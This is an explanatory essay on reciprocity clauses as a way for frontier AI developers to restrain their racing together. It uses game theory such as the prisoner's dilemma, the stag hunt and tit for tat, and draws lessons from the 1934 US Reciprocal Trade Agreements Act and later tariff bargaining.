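# Reciprocity Clauses and Mutual Restraint in Frontier AI Development

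## What a reciprocity clause is and the problem it is meant to solve

A reciprocity clause is a term in a treaty, law or company policy that makes one party's concession depend on matching concessions by others. A concession is something valuable that a party gives up, such as a protective tariff or an early product release. Governments have written such clauses into trade deals for about two centuries, and in 1934 the United States based its tariff policy on one with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. Reciprocity clauses have recently appeared in artificial intelligence, where several frontier developers now make some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals do. Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

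A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. It loses far less if everyone slows down together. A reciprocity clause, a promise that takes effect only when rivals match it, therefore seems to let a developer be careful without falling behind them. Whether it works depends on what the clause contains and what each party stands to gain by breaking it.

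### The parts of a clause

A complete clause has four parts: a concession, a condition, a test and a response. Suppose developer A commits to delaying its next big training run by three months. That delay is the concession, and the condition is that developer B delays its own run for as long. The test is a weekly check of both companies' computing records by an outside inspector. If the inspector finds B training, the response is that A may start its own run on seven days' notice. Most clauses use this kind of response, called withdrawal, in which a party takes back its concession because the other side has not kept its part.

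Real proposals often lack part of a reciprocity clause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggests asking employees of AI companies whether they would sign a conditional pledge. If at least N employees at each frontier company sign, each signatory will stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months. The concession and the condition are clear, and the condition is easy to test because anyone can count names. But the count only shows who has signed, and the signatories want one another to stop work. Someone who signs and keeps working still satisfies the condition, and the pledge as worded includes no response to that.

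### Two developers and one choice

A small example shows why the test and the response matter. Developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is overall for each company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

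If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by racing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both race, and worst by holding back alone. This order defines the dilemma, and the exact size of the payoffs matters little.

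A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the table. Even if A and B each promise, "I will hold back if you do," each still gets 5 by racing while the other keeps the promise.

A referee can make cooperation the selfish choice by tying each party's contribution to everyone else's. *Price Carbon—I Will If You Will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a game about climate policy. Ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. The referee doubles the pot and shares it out equally, so each dollar a player puts in brings that player back 20 cents. If players pledge independently, a selfish player pledges nothing. If the referee instead makes everyone pay the lowest pledge, *m* dollars, every player ends with 10 − *m* + 2*m*, or 10 + *m*, dollars. Pledging the full $10 can then no longer lose money and may gain up to $10, so a selfish player pledges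 everything.

With the same referee between A and B, the two outcomes in the table where one developer races alone are no longer possible. Both developers get 3 or both get 1, so neither needs goodwill to choose the 3. This result depends entirely on the referee, however, and frontier developers do not have one. Much of the argument about reciprocity in AI is about what could take the referee's place. It could be inspectors, governments, or just repeated interaction, since companies that face the same choice every few months can respond to racing in one round by racing in the next.

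### Three promises that sound alike

People who talk about mutual restraint in AI use at least three different promises, and often slide from one to another.

The simplest reciprocity clause is "I will if you will." Trazzi, an organiser of a protest march on the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, said the march demanded that each chief executive promise to halt work on stronger models if all the other big AI companies, and China, halt theirs. A chief executive can agree to this at little risk, because the promise requires nothing until everyone else has stopped. But if A waits for proof that B has stopped, and B waits for proof that A has, neither ever stops, even if both are sincere. And where the condition is "every other company", a single company that refuses to stop releases all the others from their promise.

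"I will unless you do not" is an escape clause, a term that lets a party lower its own standard if rivals do not meet it. It is logically equivalent to "I will if you will", since under both A holds back when B does and races when B does. The two differ in practice when A does not know what B is doing, as is usual in AI. Under "I will if you will", A races until someone shows that B has stopped, whereas under the escape clause A holds back until someone shows that B has not. The escape clause gets restraint started, but A receives a payoff of 0 for as long as B races unnoticed. It also leaves A to judge when it may stop holding back, and a company under pressure to speed up will judge this less carefully.

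"I will whatever you do" has no condition. In the table, it lets B take the 5, so anyone who recommends it must believe that the table is wrong, as it sometimes is. Parry, in the volume on carbon pricing that reprints MacKay and colleagues' essay, argues that many countries gain from taxing carbon even if no others do, because cleaner air saves lives at home. Some AI safeguards may be similar. A developer that protects its models from theft benefits itself most. A three-month delay is harder to justify by self-interest alone.

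An unconditional promise also gives up leverage. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, cites the view that a country can do well to postpone a tariff cut that would benefit it anyway, if the delay induces others to cut their tariffs sooner.

There is little evidence on how rivals would respond to one company's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI labs and finds that when one lab slows to the pace that all the labs would choose together, its rivals slow too, but only part of the way. If that is right, one lab slowing first would help somewhat, and its rivals matching it would help more.

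### If each would rather hold back

The companies' incentives change if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the lone racer runs a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else. (A 40% chance of losing everything would already lower the average payoff from 5 to 3.) If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 3 is better than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, since 1 is better than 0. Both companies holding back and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

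This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so the obstacle is trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If racing while B holds back were worth 2.9 instead of 2, A would need to be about 91% sure that B would hold back. In the original table, where it is worth 5, racing is better however sure A is.

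In a stag hunt, a reciprocity clause mainly has to assure each side that the others will comply. A public promise, a credible inspector, or even a well-attended meeting may raise everyone's *p* above the threshold, and after that the deal holds without further enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can be certain that the other will comply and still want to cheat, so the clause must provide for a response that harms the cheater.

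Frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs of that game as the standard case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It then rejects them, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

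Two recent models suggest that the answer depends on how great the danger is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it alone), but lasting joint restraint is not. At middling risk, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities) are both equilibria, so the firms face the stag hunt's problem over time. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

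In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly map the choices of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and no clause is necessary. If they fear it too little, both race, which is most likely when they are neck and neck. The region between these two, labelled Trust, is the stag hunt. In another region, the leader prefers to pause, but the laggard sees its chance and races. If the same pattern holds for companies, the closest rivals will find it hardest to reach a deal.

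In both models, each developer's choice depends on its own estimate of the risk, and frontier developers' estimates differ. Suppose developer A believes that racing alone is worth 2, while developer B believes it is worth 5. B will race whatever A does. A, knowing this, will race too, because racing when B races is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. One developer that sees a prisoner's dilemma is enough to prevent mutual restraint, even if the other sees a stag hunt, so whoever drafts a clause should probably plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

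### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The exchanges discussed so far involve named parties swapping defined things, which is only one kind of reciprocity. In a 1986 article in *International Organization*, the international relations scholar Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, equivalence is looser, the partner may be a whole group, and cooperation relies largely on norms of obligation. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, in which the parties spell out the benefits exactly and need no trust, with social exchange, in which they leave the benefits inexact and need trust. Diffuse cooperation depends on whether the group as a whole keeps functioning, and no single member's conduct determines that.

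The three-month swap between A and B is an example of specific reciprocity. Reciprocity is diffuse when developers publish their safety research, or warn one another of a dangerous flaw, without tracking who has contributed what. Under specific reciprocity, someone has to decide what counts as equal. A three-month delay by the leader may not be worth the same as three months from a company half a year behind. If the two sides disagree about this, each will think the other is cheating, and one withdrawal will lead to another. Diffuse reciprocity avoids this accounting, but it allows a company to benefit from what others share without ever contributing. Keohane thought neither was perfect, and he looked to trade institutions for ways to get some of the benefits of both.

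He became interested in reciprocity because world politics has no common government, so states that cooperate cannot count on a central enforcer. An American developer and a Chinese one are still in that situation. Two developers in San Francisco share a government, which could in principle serve as MacKay and colleagues' referee.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies released a joint statement on July 28, 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories warn that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".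 They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need, but they do not call for a pause now. The pressure they describe fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well, since holding back alone earns 0 in both. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which is the remedy for a stag hunt. In September the heads of the largest labs went further and endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Yet Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and that competition is a large part of why their proposals depend on doing it together.

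People hold three views on how to proceed, each based on a different reading of the two-developer table. The first is that matched concessions enforce themselves, because a developer that takes the 5 today can expect 1 in every later round where it might have had 3. The second is that restraint must be conditional and verified, because a developer that cannot see what its rival is doing may be getting 0 without knowing it. Amodei takes this position on a full pause, which he would support only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. The third is that a developer should not wait for its rival to match its restraint, and people who hold this view dispute that the payoff for unmatched restraint is 0. The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since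 the supposed need to coordinate rests on the premise that China would otherwise overtake it.

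## How the 1934 US trade act tied tariff cuts to partners' cuts

Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 presidential campaign had two competing drafts of a speech on tariffs. One, from allies of Cordell Hull, a Tennessee Democrat who had long fought high tariffs, proposed cutting American duties by 10% whatever other countries did. The other, from adviser Hugh Johnson, proposed negotiating reciprocal cuts with each trading partner. Roosevelt told his aide Raymond Moley to "weave the two together", which left Moley speechless, according to Irwin (2017), in *The New Deal and Reciprocal Trade Agreements, 1932-1943*. The final speech mostly followed Johnson's draft. Roosevelt won, made Hull his secretary of state, and in June 1934 signed the bargaining approach into law as the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act.

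### Why Congress did not simply cut duties

These duties came from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which Congress wrote item by item. The House committee in charge heard 1,131 witnesses over 43 days. The Senate then made 1,253 amendments (Hiscox 1999, *The Magic Bullet?*). Members traded votes, each supporting higher duties for factories in the other's district. This practice, called log-rolling, tended to push duties up (Rauchway 2025, *AHA Congressional Briefing*). The average duty on imports subject to duty rose from 40.1% in 1929 to 46.7% in 1934.

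Other countries put up barriers of their own. In their 1932 platform, the Democrats blamed Smoot-Hawley for retaliation by more than forty countries. That year Britain and its empire agreed at Ottawa to favour one another's goods, which hurt American exporters in their two most important markets, Canada and Britain. Irwin thinks that Smoot-Hawley may have provoked some of these barriers, but that repealing it would not have removed them.

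The Democrats had twice cut tariffs by ordinary legislation, in 1894 and 1913, and each time the Republicans raised them again when they returned to power. In 1934 the Democrats had large majorities and could perhaps have tried again, but unemployment was very high, and Hull later wrote that it "would have been folly" to ask Congress for repeal. Reciprocal cuts were easier to defend, because a member of Congress who accepted more imports could point to the exports that came in return.

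### What Congress delegated

*An Act To amend the Tariff Act of 1930* (1934) let the president make trade agreements with foreign governments and, to carry them out, raise or lower any American duty by up to 50%. He could not move goods between the dutiable and duty-free lists. The reciprocity condition is in the act's statement of purpose, where Congress aimed to open foreign markets "by affording corresponding market opportunities for foreign products in the United States". The president and his negotiators decided what counted as corresponding.

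Under the act, Congress approved agreements in advance, so the president could deliver what he promised without another vote. Earlier presidents had needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a trade treaty, and Rauchway cites a count in which only three of 21 attempts at reciprocal treaties succeeded. Foreign governments had little reason to offer a president anything when the Senate would probably reject the American half of the deal.

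The administration wanted this power without a time limit, but the House insisted on three years. Congress would have needed two thirds of both houses to repeal a permanent power over a president's veto, whereas a simple majority could let a temporary one lapse. The Senate Finance Committee noticed that the House's wording would have ended every provision of the act after three years, even though some agreements might have proved their worth by then. In the law as it later stood, only the president's authority to make agreements had an expiry date, and agreements already in force could continue.

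The House passed the bill by 274 to 111 and the Senate by 57 to 33, almost entirely on party lines. Congress renewed the authority for three years in both 1937 and 1940, and for two years in 1943.

### Making and ending an agreement

The State Department first sounded out a country in private. If that country was willing in principle, the department announced the talks and invited comments. Most came from exporters who wanted a particular foreign duty lowered and domestic producers who wanted to keep their own protection. An interdepartmental committee then bargained product by product. When the two governments agreed, the president put the new American duties into effect by executive order.

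Negotiators could therefore choose where to cut. They largely spared politically sensitive industries. Because the most-favoured-nation rule extended each cut to other countries, they offered cuts mainly on goods for which the partner was the principal supplier. Francis Sayre, who oversaw the programme, recalled looking for tariffs to cut without "substantial injury" to American producers. The complicated committee system also frustrated lobbyists, who could not tell which official would decide. Rauchway believes this was deliberate.

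Each agreement also set out the conditions under which either side could withdraw or modify its concessions. The act required every agreement to allow termination after at most three years, and after that on no more than six months' notice, according to the text of the law on Casemine, a legal database.

### Cuban sugar

The United States signed its first agreement under the act with Cuba on August 24, 1934, and it took effect ten days later. Cuba had supplied 13% of dutiable American imports in 1928, more than any other country, and sugar was its main product. *Did the New Deal Expand U.S. Trade?* (Irwin, 2012) reproduces a congressional table of duties before and after the agreements. The average duty on sugar and molasses fell by half, from 74% of the goods' value to 37%, which was the largest cut the act allowed.

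By September 1937 at the latest, either government could have given notice to end the agreement. Instead, they added supplementary agreements in 1939 and 1941, and the 37% duty reflects everything in force by early 1943. Cuba gained less than the halved duty suggests, because the United States had also begun to limit sugar imports by quota in 1934. The lower duty probably raised the price Cuban growers received more than it raised the quantity they could sell.

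The same table shows how unevenly negotiators used their power. The last two columns give average duties, weighted by 1939 imports, on the imports that received a reduction.

| Product group | Share of dutiable imports with a reduced duty | Duty before | Duty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar and molasses | 93% | 74% | 37% |
| Spirits and wines | 94% | 113% | 57% |
| Wood | 85% | 20% | 10% |
| Metals | 70% | 43% | 26% |
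| Farm products | 68% | 43% | 23% |
| Wool manufactures | 56% | 79% | 54% |
| Cotton manufactures | 37% | 39% | 28% |
| All groups | 63% | 56% | 32% |

The United States cut tariffs on sugar, spirits and wood by the legal maximum or close to it. Cuts on cotton and wool manufactures were smaller and covered a smaller share of imports. These goods competed with an American textile industry that had always wanted protection.

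### Exporters as a counterweight

Before the 1934 act, exporters had almost no reason to lobby against the tariffs that protected industries wanted. Shoemakers had a strong reason to lobby for a higher duty on shoes, because they gained a great deal from it. The same duty might hurt a car manufacturer slightly, by provoking a foreign government or raising costs, but no single duty did enough harm to make lobbying against it worthwhile. The act made foreign duties on American cars depend on American duties on other goods, which gave car manufacturers a direct interest in lower tariffs at home.

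Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast (1997), in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, treat the link between American and foreign tariff cuts as the act's key innovation. Hiscox lays out their model, in which all members of Congress want low foreign duties, but Democrats want lower American duties than Republicans do. Democratic leaders propose a bill, which passes only if the median member prefers it to the status quo.

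Suppose, for example, that the member in the middle would like the American duty to be 40%. This member scores each outcome by how far the American duty is from 40, plus half the foreign duty, and prefers lower scores. If both duties start at 50%, the score is 10 + 25, or 35. Cutting only the American duty to 20% gives 20 + 25, or 45, so the member votes no. Without a foreign cut, the lowest American duty the member would accept is 30%, which also scores 35. If the foreign government also cuts its duty to 20%, an American duty of 20% scores 20 + 10, or 30, and the member votes yes. Democratic leaders who want a 20% duty can therefore get it only if the foreign government cuts its duty too.

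In the model, the lower duty should also last, for two reasons. A new majority that raised it would lose the foreign cut too, so the majority's own middle member may refuse. And as trade grows, export industries expand and gain political weight while industries that compete with imports shrink, so members of both parties come to prefer lower duties than before.

Lobbying on the act began slowly, but the record fits the model reasonably well. In 1934 the House committee received just 63 letters and other messages about the bill, 59 of them hostile, and even export associations took little interest. Schnietz (2003), in *The Reaction of Private Interests to the 1934 Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act*, found archival evidence that many producer groups expected the act to lower tariffs durably, though fewer understood how its features would do so. By the 1937 renewal, cotton shippers, car manufacturers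 and the Chamber of Commerce were testifying in favour, while wool growers, miners and dairy cooperatives testified against.

### Whether the act saved itself

Others doubt that the act deserves so much credit. Congress changed its trade policy because voters had changed its membership. This contradicts a popular account, distinct from Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast's, that Congress was ashamed of Smoot-Hawley and limited its own power over tariffs. *The Institutional Foundation of U.S. Trade Policy* (Schnietz 2000) compared how members voted on the two laws. Of the 95 who had supported Smoot-Hawley and also voted in 1934, only nine backed the new act, seven of them Democrats.

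Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, likewise denies that reciprocity or delegation was ever meant to free trade policy from the influence of interest groups. This is less of a problem for Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, because their argument relies on one set of interest groups opposing another.

Hiscox's more fundamental objection is that opposition did not weaken steadily as trade grew, as it should have if the act created its own support. The programme nearly ended in 1940. An amendment requiring two thirds of the Senate to approve each agreement, which would have killed the programme, lost by only 44 votes to 41, and the renewal itself passed the Senate by five. House Republicans voted 145 to 52 for renewal in 1943 but 140 to 33 against it in 1945. Republicans, whose 1936 platform had promised repeal, won control of Congress in the 1946 elections.

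The Republicans kept the act, which Hiscox attributes mainly to the Second World War. The war had wrecked the factories of America's competitors in Europe and Asia, so American manufacturers, including many longtime protectionists, could suddenly export a great deal and had little to fear from imports. By the time competition returned, the Republicans were drawing more of their votes from exporting regions in the South and West. The Democrats were moving the other way, and in 1998 House Democrats voted 171 to 29 against giving their own president new negotiating authority. Industries hurt by imports also remained politically active, and many won exceptions.

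The war and the act may both have been necessary. Irwin and Kroszner (1997), in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, find that Republicans became more responsive to exporters, possibly because of how the act worked, and find little sign that their ideology changed. The tariff cut of 1913 offers a rough comparison, since the United States made it without getting foreign concessions in return. Republicans reversed that cut in 1922, even though the First World War had also produced an enormous American trade surplus. After the Second World War, they left the negotiated cuts in place. These two cases suggest that an export boom protects low tariffs better when exporters would lose something specific by a reversal, but they cannot settle the matter, especially as the second war did far more damage to America's rivals.

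Until the 1940s, the 1934 act survived because one party held large majorities and kept renewing it. Any support the act built came too slowly to have saved it from an early change of government, which is a caution for anyone designing a reciprocity clause today.

### How far duties fell

The United States signed 31 agreements, including supplementary ones, with 27 countries between 1934 and 1944. The average duty on dutiable imports fell from 46.7% in 1934 to 37.3% in 1939, slightly below its level before Smoot-Hawley.

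Rising import prices caused some of that fall. About two thirds of American duties were fixed sums per pound, yard or gallon. A duty of 2 cents a pound on a good that costs 4 cents is a 50% duty, and if the price rises to 5 cents it becomes a 40% duty without any change in the law. Import prices rose 11% between 1934 and 1939. Irwin had estimated that a 10% rise in prices lowers the average duty by about 6%, so higher prices would have lowered it by about 7% of 46.7, or 3.3 percentage points. Irwin credits the agreements with the other 6.1 points of the 9.4-point fall.

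Over a longer period, inflation did most of the work. Import prices rose 81% between 1945 and 1955, and Hiscox cites another calculation by Irwin in which higher prices account for more than three quarters of the fall in average duties from 1934 to 1967. Anyone who credits reciprocity with the whole decline in American tariffs is giving it several times its due. (The same arithmetic makes Smoot-Hawley look worse than it was, since falling prices pushed up the average duty in the early 1930s.)

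The US Tariff Commission estimated a larger cut. It held the mix of imports fixed as of 1939 and found that all the agreements reached by 1947 lowered the average duty from 48.2% to 32.2%. This method removes the effect of changing prices, but the estimate includes cuts from the 1940s, and Irwin's 2012 paper treats it as too high for the years before the war.

The effect on trade is harder to establish. The State Department often pointed out that exports to agreement countries rose 63% between 1934–35 and 1938–39, compared with 32% for other countries. But the United States tended to sign with nearby countries and friendly democracies, which might have bought more American goods anyway. After adjusting for the growth of each partner's economy, Irwin estimated the agreements' effect on exports at about 3% by 1938, statistically indistinguishable from zero. His estimate for 1939 was a little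 over 25%, but still too imprecise to rule out no effect. Gowa and Hicks find no rise in total American imports from partners, but a large rise in imports of specific products from specific countries, as one might expect from such selective cuts. Hull conceded in private that "only five percent" of the programme was economic and the rest political or psychological.

### Enforcement without a court

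The act created no court to judge disputes and no inspectors to look for cheating. It hardly needed inspectors, because governments publish their tariffs and collect them at the border. Each side's exporters could see what the other government charged, and they monitored it at no cost to their own government. If American customs officers had gone back to charging 74% on Cuban sugar, the importer would have known from the first bill, the Cuban shipper soon afterwards, and the Cuban government within days. Cuba could then have restored its own duties on American goods.

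A partner that did see harm could push back, as Brazil did. In December 1934 George Peek, Roosevelt's foreign trade adviser and Hull's rival, arranged to sell 800,000 bales of American cotton to Germany through a barter deal that would have displaced Brazilian cotton. Brazil, which was then negotiating its own trade agreement with the United States, threatened to break off the talks and retaliate. The State Department intervened, Roosevelt dropped Peek's plan, and Brazil signed in February 1935.

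Governments could undo tariff cuts with other trade barriers. Hiscox notes that in 1937 the United States introduced quotas on dairy products, beef, potatoes and lumber that effectively cancelled tariff cuts it had promised Canada. Still, a quota is a public rule, and exporters soon notice it. An AI developer that has paused its own training run gets no such signal when a rival starts one, so checking that partners are complying, which took almost no effort in 1934, may be the hardest part of a bargain over AI.

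### The "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump imposed what the administration called reciprocal tariffs, with a separate rate for each country. An executive order that September made any reduction depend partly on the scope and economic value of the partner's commitments. By June 2026 nine governments had signed agreements on these terms, according to *Reciprocal in Name Only* (Appleton, 2026).

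Under the 1934 act, Roosevelt's negotiators offered to lower existing duties, and a country that declined was no worse off than before. In the 2025 deals, the United States first raised its duties and then offered partial relief. Indonesia agreed to abolish about 99% of its tariffs on American goods, accept American product standards and buy American energy and aircraft. In return, the United States lowered its new tariff on Indonesian goods to 19%. The phrase "Indonesia shall" appears more than 200 times in the agreement, and "United States shall" appears nine times.

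Before 1934, the United States traditionally bargained over tariffs by threat. The Tariff Act of 1890 removed duties on sugar, coffee, hides and a few other goods, and let the president restore them against countries that treated American exports unfairly. It led to ten agreements in two years, according to The American Conservative's *Reciprocal Tariffs Are Not Enough* (2025). *The institutional foundations of hegemony* (Haggard, 1988) describes the 1934 act as a break with this approach, which had relied more on threatening discrimination than on offering lower duties.

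A threat can win larger concessions than an offer, but the 2025 tariff deals have a weaker legal basis than those made under the 1934 act. Congress had authorised Roosevelt's bargains in advance. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency powers law behind the 2025 tariffs did not authorise tariffs, and the administration has said it will not submit its agreements to Congress unless they change existing law. The president can also change the American side of each deal by executive order. Appleton expects partners to back out of terms they accepted under pressure once the pressure lifts. There is some precedent for this. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, the other eleven suspended 22 of its provisions, almost all of them American priorities.

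## The case that matched concessions enforce themselves

The United States and Cuba kept to their 1934 tariff agreement, and twice added to it, with no court to enforce it. On one view, this is just what to expect. If two parties can see what the other does and expect to deal with each other again, each keeps its own concession in order to go on receiving the other's. Two AI developers would then need no referee to slow down together, only a clear view of each other's work. (A blurred view weakens the argument a good deal.)

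### The price of breaking a deal

Suppose developers A and B face the same choice every three months, with no fixed end. As before, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each announces that it will hold back until either of them races, and then race forever.

A's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It gives a payoff two rounds away a weight of δ², one three rounds away δ³, and so on.

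- Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Racing now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, holding back is worth 15 to A and racing is worth 9. With a discount factor of 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so A races. A bigger payoff for racing alone raises this threshold. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, A would need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to hold back.

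The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be another round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory race between two AI companies that, from the fifth round on, has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Even a perfectly patient player should then weight the next round at 0.8. If the players knew which round was the last, they would race in it, since there would be no later cooperation to lose. Expecting that, they would also race in the round before, and the deal would unravel back to the start. A developer that expects somebody to win the AI race outright in two years is in roughly this position.

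When companies don't respond to each other's choices, only a high risk of disaster can deter them from unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows this for a race game of the same kind, in which companies choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely. Two safe companies earn 59 each, while a company that defects to unsafe development earns about 122 unless a disaster wipes out everything it has. Mutual safety is stable only if the chance of that disaster is at least 51.5%.

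The formula shows that joint restraint can last, but not that it will ever begin, because two developers that expect each other to race forever are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated play leaves unexplained how the players arrive at the good equilibrium.

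### Tit for tat

Permanent racing is a clumsy threat because it punishes a single lapse forever. It lowers each side's payoff by 2 per round, and after a year or so both would want to return to mutual restraint. If they know this in advance, the threat is a much weaker deterrent.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy, in which a player holds back in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other did in the round before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 by running two computer tournaments with the same payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). In the first, 14 programs and one that moved at random met one another in matches of 200 rounds. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won. Axelrod published the results and invited people to do better. The second tournament drew 62 entries, and tit for tat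 won again. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, since it never races first, but it won on total points because it got so many opponents to cooperate.

Tit for tat requires more patience than the threat of permanent racing. A rival facing it can alternate between racing and holding back, collecting payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. These payoffs are worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady restraint is worth at least as much only if δ is two thirds or more.

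Tit-for-tat's larger weakness is how it responds to mistakes. Suppose A's pause starts a week late and B treats this as racing. B races in the next round, A copies B in the round after, and the two keep taking turns retaliating, which gives each an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Further mistakes can lead both to race at the same time. If mistakes are rare but never stop, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the table in the long run and average 2.25, the same as if both had chosen by tossing coins.

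Later researchers therefore looked for more forgiving strategies. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that a player should let some defections pass, about one in three with these payoffs. Forgiving more than that invites exploitation, as had already happened in Axelrod's second tournament, where other entrants took advantage of a program that retaliated only after two defections in a row. It came 24th, though it would have won the first tournament.

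Another repair is contrition. A player that knows it raced, by accident or not, holds back in the next round while the other side races, and then both return to holding back. The offender gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 5. This also makes the punishment credible, because the victim gains from carrying it out. Under plain tit for tat, a patient victim would rather forgive than begin a long series of retaliations, and the offender may count on that. Similarly, a clause between developers could require a company that started a training run early to stop for one extra round while its rival caught up.

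### What a country gains from its own tariff

The payoff of 5 for racing alone has so far been an assumption. In *An Economic Theory of GATT*, Staiger and Bagwell (1999) explain where such a payoff comes from in the case of tariffs. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, is the 1947 pact that extended the American approach of the 1930s to many countries.) A large country that taxes imports buys less of them, so foreign exporters cut their prices to keep some of the business, and in doing so pay part of the tax.

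Suppose a country imports 50 machines at $50 each. For every $1 the price rises, its buyers want one machine fewer, and for every $1 less that exporters receive per machine, they supply one fewer. The government then puts a $20 duty on each machine. Buyers now pay $60, exporters receive $40, and trade falls to 40 machines. The treasury collects $800. Buyers lose $450, from higher prices and machines they no longer buy, so the country gains $350 overall. The foreign exporters lose $450.

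Now suppose the other country does the same to a second product that it imports. Each country gains $350 on its imports and loses $450 on its exports, so both are $100 worse off than under free trade. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs of 350, 0, −100 and −450. By the same formula, a threat of permanent tariffs protects free trade if the discount factor is at least 350/450, or about 0.78.

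Reciprocity works here because of the terms of trade, the price a country gets for its exports relative to the price it pays foreigners for its imports. When only one country has the duty, it sells at $50 and buys at $40. When both have it, each sells and buys at $40, and when neither has it, each sells and buys at $50. The ratio therefore stays the same when both countries add or remove the duty together. A government that must match its partner cannot make foreigners pay for its tariff and is left with only the damage the tariff does at home. Similarly, under the GATT, if one government raises a duty it had agreed to limit, its partners may withdraw concessions of equivalent value, which restores the original ratio.

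In Staiger and Bagwell's theory, reciprocity removes the part of a tariff that exists at foreigners' expense, even when governments favour particular industries for political reasons. As Raimondos-Møller and Woodland summarise the argument in *Reciprocity and welfare*, it requires both reciprocity and non-discrimination. Without non-discrimination, two countries could improve their terms of trade at the expense of a third.

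The theory is less informative about governments that can cheat by other means. In a different model by DeRemer, politically powerful exporters push for reciprocal tariff cuts so deep that producers facing imports lose more than consumers gain. Governments then want to help those producers through disguised protection. The American quotas of 1937, which cancelled tariff cuts promised to Canada, look a lot like such protection.

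In AI, the counterpart of the terms of trade would have to be the developers' position relative to one another. If A is six months ahead of B and both delay by three months, A keeps its six-month lead, but if only A delays, its lead is halved. Matched delays could thus remove whatever a developer gains from speed at its rivals' expense, such as customers, staff and investors the rivals would otherwise have won.

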